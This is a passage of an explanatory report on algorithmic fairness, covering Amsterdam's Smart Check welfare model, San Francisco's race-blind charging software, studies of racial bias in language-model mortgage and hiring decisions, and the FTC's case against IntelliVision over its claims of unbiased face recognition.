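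These requirements could help a rejected applicant find out that an automated system influenced the decision, but they do not oblige the organisation to look for a fairer system. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, and the new law prevents developers and users from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims to each other by contract (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

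### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and users instead of relying on a search for alternatives in court. But an organisation can't measure a disparity between ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, extended this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

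The permission is narrow. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the conditions for high-risk systems in the new Article 4a:

- The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organisation must restrict reuse of the data and keep them secure.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

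The third and fourth conditions may conflict with the need for repeated testing. A lender that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a model will need new data to check whether the correction still works on later applicants.

The same amending law delayed the duties on high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they will apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

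The AI Act's high-risk duties will require providers to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it, but not to adopt the fairest model of comparable accuracy. Until December 2027, the Act allows a European lender to use ethnicity data to look for bias in its credit model, but does not require it to look. The EU's older equality laws prohibit indirect discrimination, a concept close to disparate impact, whether or not a decision involves AI.

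## Why did Amsterdam's corrected welfare model turn out biased in use?

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias by nationality in 2022, before the EU had an AI Act. The city had a strong reason to be careful because a national algorithm for spotting childcare benefit fraud had helped cause a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to avoid the same mistakes. The case is unusually well documented. *Applied and Filtered* notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in real use are still rare.

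### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screened each benefit application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening so that investigators would check fewer people and find more errors among them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

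The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The 15 facts included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which differed greatly from ordinary applications. The city had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them.

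### The first model

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures. The last two rows of the table follow from those four by arithmetic.

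| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate | 60% | 47% |
| False negative rate | 41% | 56% |

The pattern resembles the one found in COMPAS. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in theirs, but flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct.

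The figures also imply that the model predicted poorly. It classified 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly, while flagging all of them would have been correct for 60%. It did somewhat better for Dutch applicants, classifying 60% correctly, compared with 53% if it had flagged nobody.

When the city applied the same test to its caseworkers, it found the opposite bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

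### Why the city chose the false positive share

City officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly because unnecessary investigations can harm people. They rejected the share of flags that were wrong as a fairness measure because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

Spreading the burden evenly is a reasonable aim, but a high base rate lowers the false positive share, as in the two-group example. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch share of 13.70%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. The share and the rate would be nearly equal among ordinary applicants if only about 7% of them had applications worth investigating.

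The measure also leaves out missed errors, which matter if the goal is to prevent debt. The first model missed 56% of the Dutch applications worth investigating and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. Some of those applicants might later have had to repay money.

### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula, which comes from Kamiran and Calders:

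weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

In the two-group example, half the people are in group A, and the outcome is true for 40% of all people. If group and outcome were unrelated, 20% of all people would be in A and have a true outcome. The actual figure is 25%, so each of those people gets a weight of 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
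|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, outcome true | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Group A, outcome not true | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| Group B, outcome true | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Group B, outcome not true | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

After weighting, both groups appear to have a base rate of 40%. A model that knew each person's group would then estimate high scorers' risk at 61% in group A and 78% in group B. These scores would no longer be calibrated, because the real risk is still 70% in both groups. The effect on decisions depends on the threshold. At 56% the system would still flag all the high scorers, but at 65% it would flag nobody in group A.

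Amsterdam adjusted the weights in the same directions. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. But its model did not use nationality, so the new weights could change scores only through other facts about applicants. If non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses on file, for example, the new weights might reduce how much additional addresses raised anyone's score. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections have less predictable effects when a model doesn't use group membership.

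Their own simulations show which group's errors increase when a model does use it. In one set, a minority making up 20% of the population had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting raised the minority's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the narrowing in the gap between the groups came from this increase, and the rest from better results for the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it did not reflect the shift in errors from the majority to the minority.

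Reweighting reduces accuracy more for the minority because it pulls both groups towards the overall base rate, which is closer to the larger group's. In medical screening, the extra missed cases are clearly harmful. In a welfare check, they mean fewer investigations for the minority, but also more undetected errors that could turn into debts.

These simulations assume the labels are right. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled too many non-Western applicants as worth investigating, reweighting could bring the model closer to the truth. Amsterdam didn't know how common such errors were.

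### What the correction fixed

Reweighting nearly equalized the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants on the city's test data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which persisted. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before reweighting, and the difference grew afterwards. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The difference in the share of wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

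Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of problems like these. He wrote to officials that balancing results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

Smart Check began screening real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

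Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the corrected model "both biased and ineffective". The model was now biased in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main task, as the number of investigations rose while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

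Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. Smart Check had cost €500,000 by the city's rough estimate, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the bias changed direction

The best explanation for the extra investigations is that the threshold was too low. A model learns how common an outcome is from its training data, and cases worth investigating were far more common in Amsterdam's training data than among live applications. If they made up half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, assuming the two sets of cases were otherwise alike. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

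Neither a low threshold nor the fall in base rates explains why the bias reversed. Suppose reweighting had equalised the false positive share at 14% when the base rates were 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The false positive rates would then have been about 35% and 26%. If those rates had stayed the same while both base rates fell to 7%, the shares would have become 33% and 25%. Non-Dutch applicants would again have been worse off, which is the opposite of what happened.

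Another possibility is that the correction went too far. Ionescu and colleagues found one such case in their simulations, where reweighting a decision tree that had almost no gap in false negative rates created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. In Amsterdam, an adjustment that balanced the groups on applications from 2021 and early 2022 could have been too strong for 2023 applicants, especially because it worked through facts that were only loosely related to nationality. But overcorrection can't easily explain the results for men and women, because the city had not tried to correct that gap and the reweighted model was still biased against men in testing. Something unrelated to overcorrection changed between the test and the pilot.

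The applicants may have changed. Investigators may also have judged them differently, since re-examining an old file without consequences is different from investigating a live application. The pilot's bias against women and Dutch nationals matched the bias the city had found in its caseworkers. If investigators were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, any screening method would seem to flag those groups wrongly more often. This explanation is only a guess, and it fits poorly with the first test, in which investigators also checked the flags but the bias was in the opposite direction.

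A caseworker's decision on each pilot application would have helped to tell these explanations apart. Pulitzer Center reports that people reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

The data have other weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent the city code to run and received totals for each group. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its bias report.

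### Could the reversal be due to chance?

Lighthouse Reports published the pilot's counts for each group in a separate dataset, but its article gives the differences as percentages and does not test whether they are statistically significant. The only count in the coverage is the total, nearly 1,600 applications, which is enough to work out what a significant result would have required.

Suppose 800 of the applicants were men and 800 were women, which is close to the best case for detecting a difference, and the model wrongly flagged 50 men and 61 women, a gap of 22%. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than a quarter of the time. For a 22% gap to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, the model would have had to wrongly flag at least 310 people, or about one applicant in five. If half its flags were wrong, it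 would have flagged nearly 40% of all applicants.

That is possible, because the first model flagged 35% of Dutch and 53% of non-Dutch applicants in the figures above. But it would be more than five times the rate at which caseworkers flagged people. The reported 22% is therefore not enough to establish that the model was biased against women in general. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, so chance is a less likely explanation there, but confirming this would require the size of the gap and the number of people in each group.

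The number of comparisons adds to the doubt. Lighthouse Reports examined eight groupings, by characteristics such as age, gender, citizenship and parenthood. Even if the model had no real bias, eight independent comparisons would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result. The groupings overlap, so the true chance is lower. The number of comparisons matters less for nationality, because the city had singled it out before the pilot.

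The same uncertainty makes it impossible to say the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Hardly any pilot of this size could have ruled out discrimination with certainty, because in a small sample the measured rates can be equal even when the true rates differ.

### Does reducing one bias always increase another?

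The impossibility theorems show that certain definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once when base rates differ between groups, unless prediction is perfect. They do not rule out a change that narrows several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result in describing the city's difficulties. It writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", and calls this mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ.

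Amsterdam's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had ignored one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | After ignoring one in five flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 7.9 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.2 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 3.0 points |
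| Wrong among those flagged | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Four gaps shrink and none grows, so this change would not have made the model less fair by any of these definitions. The city would still have had good reasons not to make it. It would have had to use nationality openly, and accuracy for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen by 3.5 points, because most of the flags were correct. A better model could have avoided that loss of accuracy. If it had predicted perfectly, the gap in the share flagged would have fallen to 13 points and the other four gaps to zero.

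The claim is weaker still for the measure that Amsterdam chose, because

false positive share = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

If a system flags 40% of each group and 35% of the flags are wrong in each, then 14% of each group is wrongly flagged. This false positive share is the city's measure, and it can be equal across groups alongside statistical parity and equally reliable flags, even with base rates of 60% and 47%. The false positive rate, which is the proportion wrongly flagged among people who should not be flagged, would still differ, at about 35% and 26%. Lighthouse Reports' argument moves between the share and the rate, but of the two, only the rate appears in the theorems.

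"Whack-a-mole" is a fair description of what happened in Amsterdam, since the correction did widen other gaps. But nothing shows that the harm to parents was unavoidable. The city had not checked for that harm, so it had not looked for a version of the model that would prevent it.

### What people concluded

De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep refining the model, perhaps for another 12 months. Groot Wassink thought he would have found it very difficult to defend such a biased model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, later said that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again, and that starting with such a complicated system had perhaps been unfortunate.

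About six weeks before the pilot's end was announced, the city executive wrote to Amsterdam's court of audit that a ban on algorithms was undesirable and unnecessary. The letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), argued that well-designed algorithms could reduce bias, and that bias in human decisions was at least as hard to detect. It does not mention Smart Check, but the city's tests of its caseworkers support the point about human bias.

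The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from early on. It persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to leave out age. In March 2022 it still called for the experiment to stop, because the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, correctly says that the council provided "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but leaves out its main advice, which was to stop the experiment.

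The 3% figure is a stronger objection to a fraud detector than to Smart Check, which also looked for honest mistakes that could lead to debt. Still, the council objected to using such a system on welfare applicants at all, so no reduction in the share of false positives would have satisfied it. De Zwart shared this view and suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A false positive in that system would probably mean that someone received an unnecessary letter.

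In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that measurements and technical corrections are never enough on their own to detect or prevent discrimination. Whether a system discriminates also depends on what happens to the people it selects, whether they already belong to a marginalised group, and whether they can challenge a mistake in time. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that officials had told councillors about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, so elected politicians had not debated what kinds of profiling were justified.

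Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, made the same point about the decision to stop using it. That decision returned applicants to a process the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said, when she heard about that bias, that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

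## Do press reports overstate the elimination of bias?

Some press reports overstate the elimination of bias, but the overstatement often starts in the announcements they cover. A redaction tool for prosecutors and an experiment with mortgage applications are useful cases because researchers published detailed results for both. In each case, officials or universities made bold claims when they announced the work, and reporters differed mainly in how much context they added.

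### San Francisco's redaction tool

In June 2019, San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, announced software that would "take race out of the equation" when his prosecutors decided whom to charge. The Computational Policy Lab, then at Stanford University, built it to search police reports and replace clues to a suspect's race with neutral labels. The clues included stated race, hair and eye colour, names, street addresses and neighbourhoods. The software also hid police officers' names, because prosecutors may remember where an officer works.

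A prosecutor read the redacted report first and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full report, looked at any photographs or video, and made the final decision. Anyone who changed their decision had to explain why. The tool therefore hid race only during the provisional decision, not the final one.

Some coverage was careful. Axios' *A program to mask suspects' race for better charging decisions* called the tool "a modest step" and compared it to an advanced search-and-replace function. Both that article and the Associated Press' *San Francisco prosecutors turn to AI to reduce racial bias* (2019) mentioned a 2017 study, commissioned by the district attorney's office, that found large racial disparities in the city's criminal justice system but "little evidence of overt bias" among prosecutors. The Associated Press also quoted Phillip Atiba Goff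 of the Center for Policing Equity, who doubted that even a person could remove every clue to race.

Other outlets left this out. Courthouse News' *San Francisco DA Turns to AI to Tame Racial Bias* repeats Gascón's promise that race would play no role in the office's decisions but does not mention the 2017 study. Futurism's *San Francisco Is Using AI to Try to Make Courts Less Racist* has a mild headline, but its picture caption says the city hopes the tool "will eliminate racial bias" from charging.

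Gascón told the radio station KALW that people are "incapable of removing our biases". That is a good argument for hiding race from prosecutors instead of training them to ignore it. But it also implies that any bias could return as soon as prosecutors read the full report.

### What the developers found

Two years later, the developers published their own evaluation, *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021), which first tested how well the software hid race in about 400 cases. One of the researchers and several computer models tried to tell which reports involved a Black suspect. The table gives the chance that each would rank a report with a Black suspect above one without. Random guessing would score 50%.

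| Who was guessing, and from what | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|
| Model, full report | 92% |
| Model, redacted report and basic case details | 75% |
| Researcher, redacted reports in pairs | 70% |
| Researcher, redacted reports one at a time | 65% |
| Model, alleged crime only | 63% |

Redaction made race much harder to guess but did not hide it completely. The model with the redacted report guessed race clearly better than the model that knew only the alleged crime, which a prosecutor has to see. Some of that advantage may have come from suspects' ages, or from labels such as gang involvement, which prosecutors also saw. In 30 reports that the researcher redacted by hand for comparison, the software found 97% of the details that needed hiding. Each report had about 100 such details, so the software missed about three per report.

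Computational Policy Lab, which developed the software, says on its *Blind Charging* website that it hides race "close to the theoretical limit". The researcher's guesses about race support this claim, but the model's guesses do not. Prosecutors who read police reports every day might also notice clues that the researcher missed.

The tool also probably had little bias to remove from San Francisco's charging decisions. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues analysed six years of earlier decisions, adjusting for the alleged crime, the suspect's recent arrests and other facts. They found no statistically significant difference in charging between white suspects and Black or Hispanic ones, which agrees with the 2017 study. The tool might have more effect elsewhere. Starr and Rehavi studied 36,659 people in the federal system and traced much of the racial gap in sentences to prosecutors' initial charges.

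Finally, the developers compared charging rates in cases with and without a race-blind review.

| Suspects | Charged after a race-blind review | Charged without one |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

The developers describe these differences as generally small, but the 17-point difference for Hispanic suspects is not. It may have arisen because the two sets of cases differed. The office chose cases for redaction at random, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the review.

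After adjustment for such differences, race-blind review multiplied the odds of charging Hispanic suspects, relative to white suspects, by 1.5 (margin of error 0.8 to 2.8). For Black suspects, the figure was 0.7 (0.4 to 1.3). The pilot results are therefore consistent with a tool that helped Black suspects, harmed Hispanic suspects or had no effect. The developers acknowledge that the sample was too small for precise estimates.

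Hiding race can do harm in at least two ways. An employer can't make allowances for a minority applicant's weak record without knowing that the applicant belongs to a minority, and the same could be true of a prosecutor. Removing names and other personal details might also make prosecutors less sympathetic. They recommended charges in 68% of cases after reading the redacted reports, but filed them in 57% after seeing all the evidence. The developers suggest that prosecutors may instead have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did.

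The final decision differed from the provisional one in 144 of 416 cases (35%). New evidence could explain many of these changes, but nobody can tell from the totals how often race played a part.

Even perfect redaction would affect only one stage of the process. The Associated Press reported that Black people were 6% of the county's population but 41% of those arrested between 2008 and 2014. Redaction can't change who is arrested, or a policy of treating some offences more harshly than others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of prosecutors being stricter about crack than powder cocaine, a policy that would burden minorities more even if every decision were race-blind.

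### A law before the results

San Francisco used the tool for only a few months. Yolo County adopted a version in 2021, and in 2022 California passed a law requiring prosecutors across the state to make race-blind initial charging decisions from January 2025. The law's stated aim is to "reduce the potential for unconscious bias", according to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026). But GovTech's *Shifting to ‘Race-Blind’ Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys’ Technology*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, says that the law "seeks to eliminate both overt and subconscious bias", though it also says that the results of the practice "are not yet clear".

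The Computational Policy Lab says that legislators "recognized the success of our pilot deployments". The pilots showed that software could hide most clues to race and that prosecutors could work with it, but not that the software reduced bias. Alex Chohlas-Wood, who co-directs the lab, calls the effect on charging decisions "the big open question" in Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind*.

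*Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that a study of Yolo County's data found no statistically significant variation in charging by race. District attorney Jeff Reisig called this "great news". The finding is reassuring about the county's prosecutors but is not evidence that the redaction tool works, because a county with no gap before redaction would also have none afterwards.

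The published tests may not describe the software that prosecutors now use. Poggio reports that the lab has replaced the original program with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The lab supplied 34 of California's 58 counties in 2025, and other counties bought or built their own tools. Staff in Yolo County were still looking for clues to remove, such as mentions of quinceañeras, Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday.

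San Francisco itself was not complying with the law in early 2025. Its district attorney said the office needed about $1.4 million more a year for software and staff. In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates decided that counties and cities could recover their costs from the state.

A randomised trial should provide better evidence. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) is a registered plan to assign about 49,000 cases in five prosecutors' offices to race-blind or ordinary review. The trial mainly tests whether race-blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The registration contained no results when the researchers last updated it in December 2024, and Poggio reported in July 2025 that findings might appear in 2026.

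Even this trial could miss a modest benefit. The researchers calculated that the trial had an 81% chance of detecting an effect if the existing gap was 2.75 percentage points and the tool removed 90% of it. If the tool removed only half, the chance would be about one in three. The San Francisco pilot had just over 400 race-blind reviews instead of the planned 34,000, so it had almost no chance of detecting effects of this size.

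### Telling a language model not to be biased

A second case concerns language models that judge applications. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining a stated race (Black or white) with one of three credit scores. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge. The versions were otherwise identical, so any average difference between Black and white applicants had to come from the stated race.

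They then repeated the test with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. In a separate test, they told the model to comply with fair lending laws.

| Instruction | Black applicants' approval rate, compared with white applicants' | Black applicants' interest rate, compared with white applicants' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
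| Use no bias | About equal | 0.14 points higher |
| Comply with fair lending laws | About 2.6 points lower | About 0.25 points higher |

The instruction to use no bias closed the approval gap but left 40% of the interest-rate gap. On an average loan of $334,000, a rate 0.14 percentage points higher would cost about $10,000 more over 30 years. Bowen and colleagues write that the instruction "moderates but does not eliminate" the interest-rate bias.

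*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find*, Lehigh University's August 2024 press release on an earlier version of the study, was less precise. It says the bias "virtually disappeared" and quotes Donald Bowen, the lead researcher, as saying that the instruction "almost exactly undid it". Both statements are accurate for approvals but not for interest rates. The headline of Public Citizen's blog post, *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, goes on to say that the disparities "can be eliminated".

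The trade publication National Mortgage News gave a fuller account than the university. Its article, *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, has a strong headline but reports both results, including the 60% reduction in the interest-rate gap. The article quotes a sentence found in that earlier version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (July 2024), so the researchers probably knew about the remaining gap when the university issued its release.

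All these accounts also omit that Bowen and colleagues tested the instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo, and only with applications that stated the applicant's race. A real application is more likely to reveal race through a name or address. Without the instruction, distinctively Black names lowered the approval rate by 1.3 points and raised the interest rate by 0.10 points. These gaps are smaller than when race was stated, but the instruction might not work when the model infers race.

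The experiment also defined "bias" specifically as treating two applicants differently when only their race differed. The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, and Amsterdam's welfare model did not use nationality. Both would have passed a test that changed only those facts. A language model that ignored race could still produce unequal error rates between groups. Passing such a test rules out one kind of discrimination, but it does little to show whether a model meets the definitions of group fairness at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

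### When the test becomes more realistic

Anti-bias instructions proved much less reliable in a later study of hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, note that simple instructions had been enough to remove demographic bias in earlier controlled tests. They added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instructions then failed, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or sexes. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

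The instruction to accept only the top 10% may matter because a model that recommends nearly everyone has little room to favour one group. In the mortgage experiment, Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models without the anti-bias instruction, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models from Meta approved every application. A headline based only on approvals could have described this model as unbiased, since it had no racial gap in them. But it still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, as did all the others.

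Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to race or gender. They identified these patterns using simple artificial examples, then neutralised them while the model was judging candidates. This usually reduced the differences to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%, while largely preserving the models' performance.

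That is a large improvement, but it does not eliminate the bias. If 5,000 people from each of two groups applied for jobs, a one-percentage-point difference would mean 50 fewer interviews for one group. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which employers using a commercial model through its maker's service usually don't have.

The two studies tested different tasks and different models, so their results are compatible. Together they are good evidence that an instruction that works in one test may fail in another. AI companies have since released newer models, so an employer or lender would need to test the model it planned to use, with its own instructions and realistic applications.

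### From a measurement to a headline

A common mistake in claims about reducing bias is to treat a reduction as elimination. When the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) announced a study, its AI officer, Michael Akinwumi, said it indicated that lenders could reduce the disparity in mortgage approvals "without undercutting accuracy and profitability". This is plausible, since equally accurate models can approve different people. But Akinwumi added that applying the findings "could help eliminate lending bias". Lending bias can also affect interest rates, property valuations and who applies, and a smaller gap in approvals would not fix these by itself.

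Some press reports also mistakenly treat one measure as if it were bias in general. For example, the 84% reduction reported for the US health programme was in one measure of excess illness, and the Essex headlines about "higher accuracy on Black faces" described only correct matches.

A third mistake is to assume that a test result will hold once the system is in use. Amsterdam balanced its welfare model on test data, but the bias changed direction in the pilot. The Home Office described its new face-matching algorithm as "without bias" before police forces had started using it for national searches. Companies also have an interest in making such claims. In 2024, US regulators challenged IntelliVision for advertising its face-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias.

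Finally, announcements can describe a tool's intended effect as if it had been demonstrated. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* describes the redaction software as "mitigating the influence of racial bias" on prosecutors' decisions, although the same page announces a randomised trial to measure the software's effect.

A few examples can't show how often press reports make these errors. Measuring that would require a random sample of articles about attempts to reduce bias. Researchers could compare each article with the study behind it and record which measure had improved, by how much and in what setting. They would also have to count articles that made bias sound worse than it was, or they would find errors in only one direction.

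### Reports that overstate bias

Press coverage of the mortgage experiment also made the opposite error, overstating bias. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval from GPT-4 Turbo. National Mortgage News attributed this figure to GPT-4, a different model, which showed virtually no racial gap in approvals. The average across models was about 52 points, excluding the smaller Llama 3 model, which approved everyone.

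Other coverage made the experiment sound closer to real lending than it was. Gross (2024) described "clear racial bias" in the models' recommendations under the headline *As AI takes the helm of decision making*, which suggests that AI was already in charge. The models did show bias in the experiment, but no applicant gained or lost a loan because of it. Bowen and colleagues chose mortgages as a test case and did not expect lenders to use general-purpose language models directly for underwriting.

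Overstating bias can also mislead the people who have to fix it. Lighthouse Reports claimed that reducing one bias always increases another, and a city that believed this might stop looking for a fairer version of its model. A lender that read only about the 120-point gap might reject every language model, although the gap varied widely between models.

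## What evidence would justify a claim of unbiased outcomes?

From late 2018 to early 2024, the California company IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". Its parent company sold home security systems and touch panels that used the software. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, accused IntelliVision of making the claim without evidence.

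The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim. The company had submitted its algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the institute's published error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision advertised that its software was unbiased because it was trained on "millions of faces", but according to the complaint, the company had trained it on images of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those images. Even training on millions of faces would have been weak evidence, because varied training data don't guarantee equal results.

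IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement became final in January 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not claim that its face recognition lacks bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must run the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must also keep a record of:

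- the dates, methods and results of all tests
- the number and source of the images, and the number of different people in them
- any changes to the images, such as different lighting
- any information it collected on demographics and skin tone
- anything that qualifies or contradicts the results.

A company that claims unbiased outcomes needs evidence when it makes the claim, and testing afterwards isn't enough, according to the FTC's business guidance *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?* (Ensor, 2024). The FTC said when it announced the case that each violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $51,744.

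The order does not specify which error rates to compare, how many people to test or how large a gap would count as bias. Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, supported the settlement but did not want it to define "bias". He writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that unequal error rates are only one possible meaning. Others concern what the developers intended, how careful they were, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so he thought the company had to support its claim under every reasonable meaning.

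A reader could reasonably take "unbiased" to mean that a risk score has equal error rates across groups or that its flags are equally reliable for each group. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system can't provide both, so no test could support the claim under both readings. A company that sells such a system can only justify a narrower claim about a particular measure.

### Decide what to measure before seeing the results

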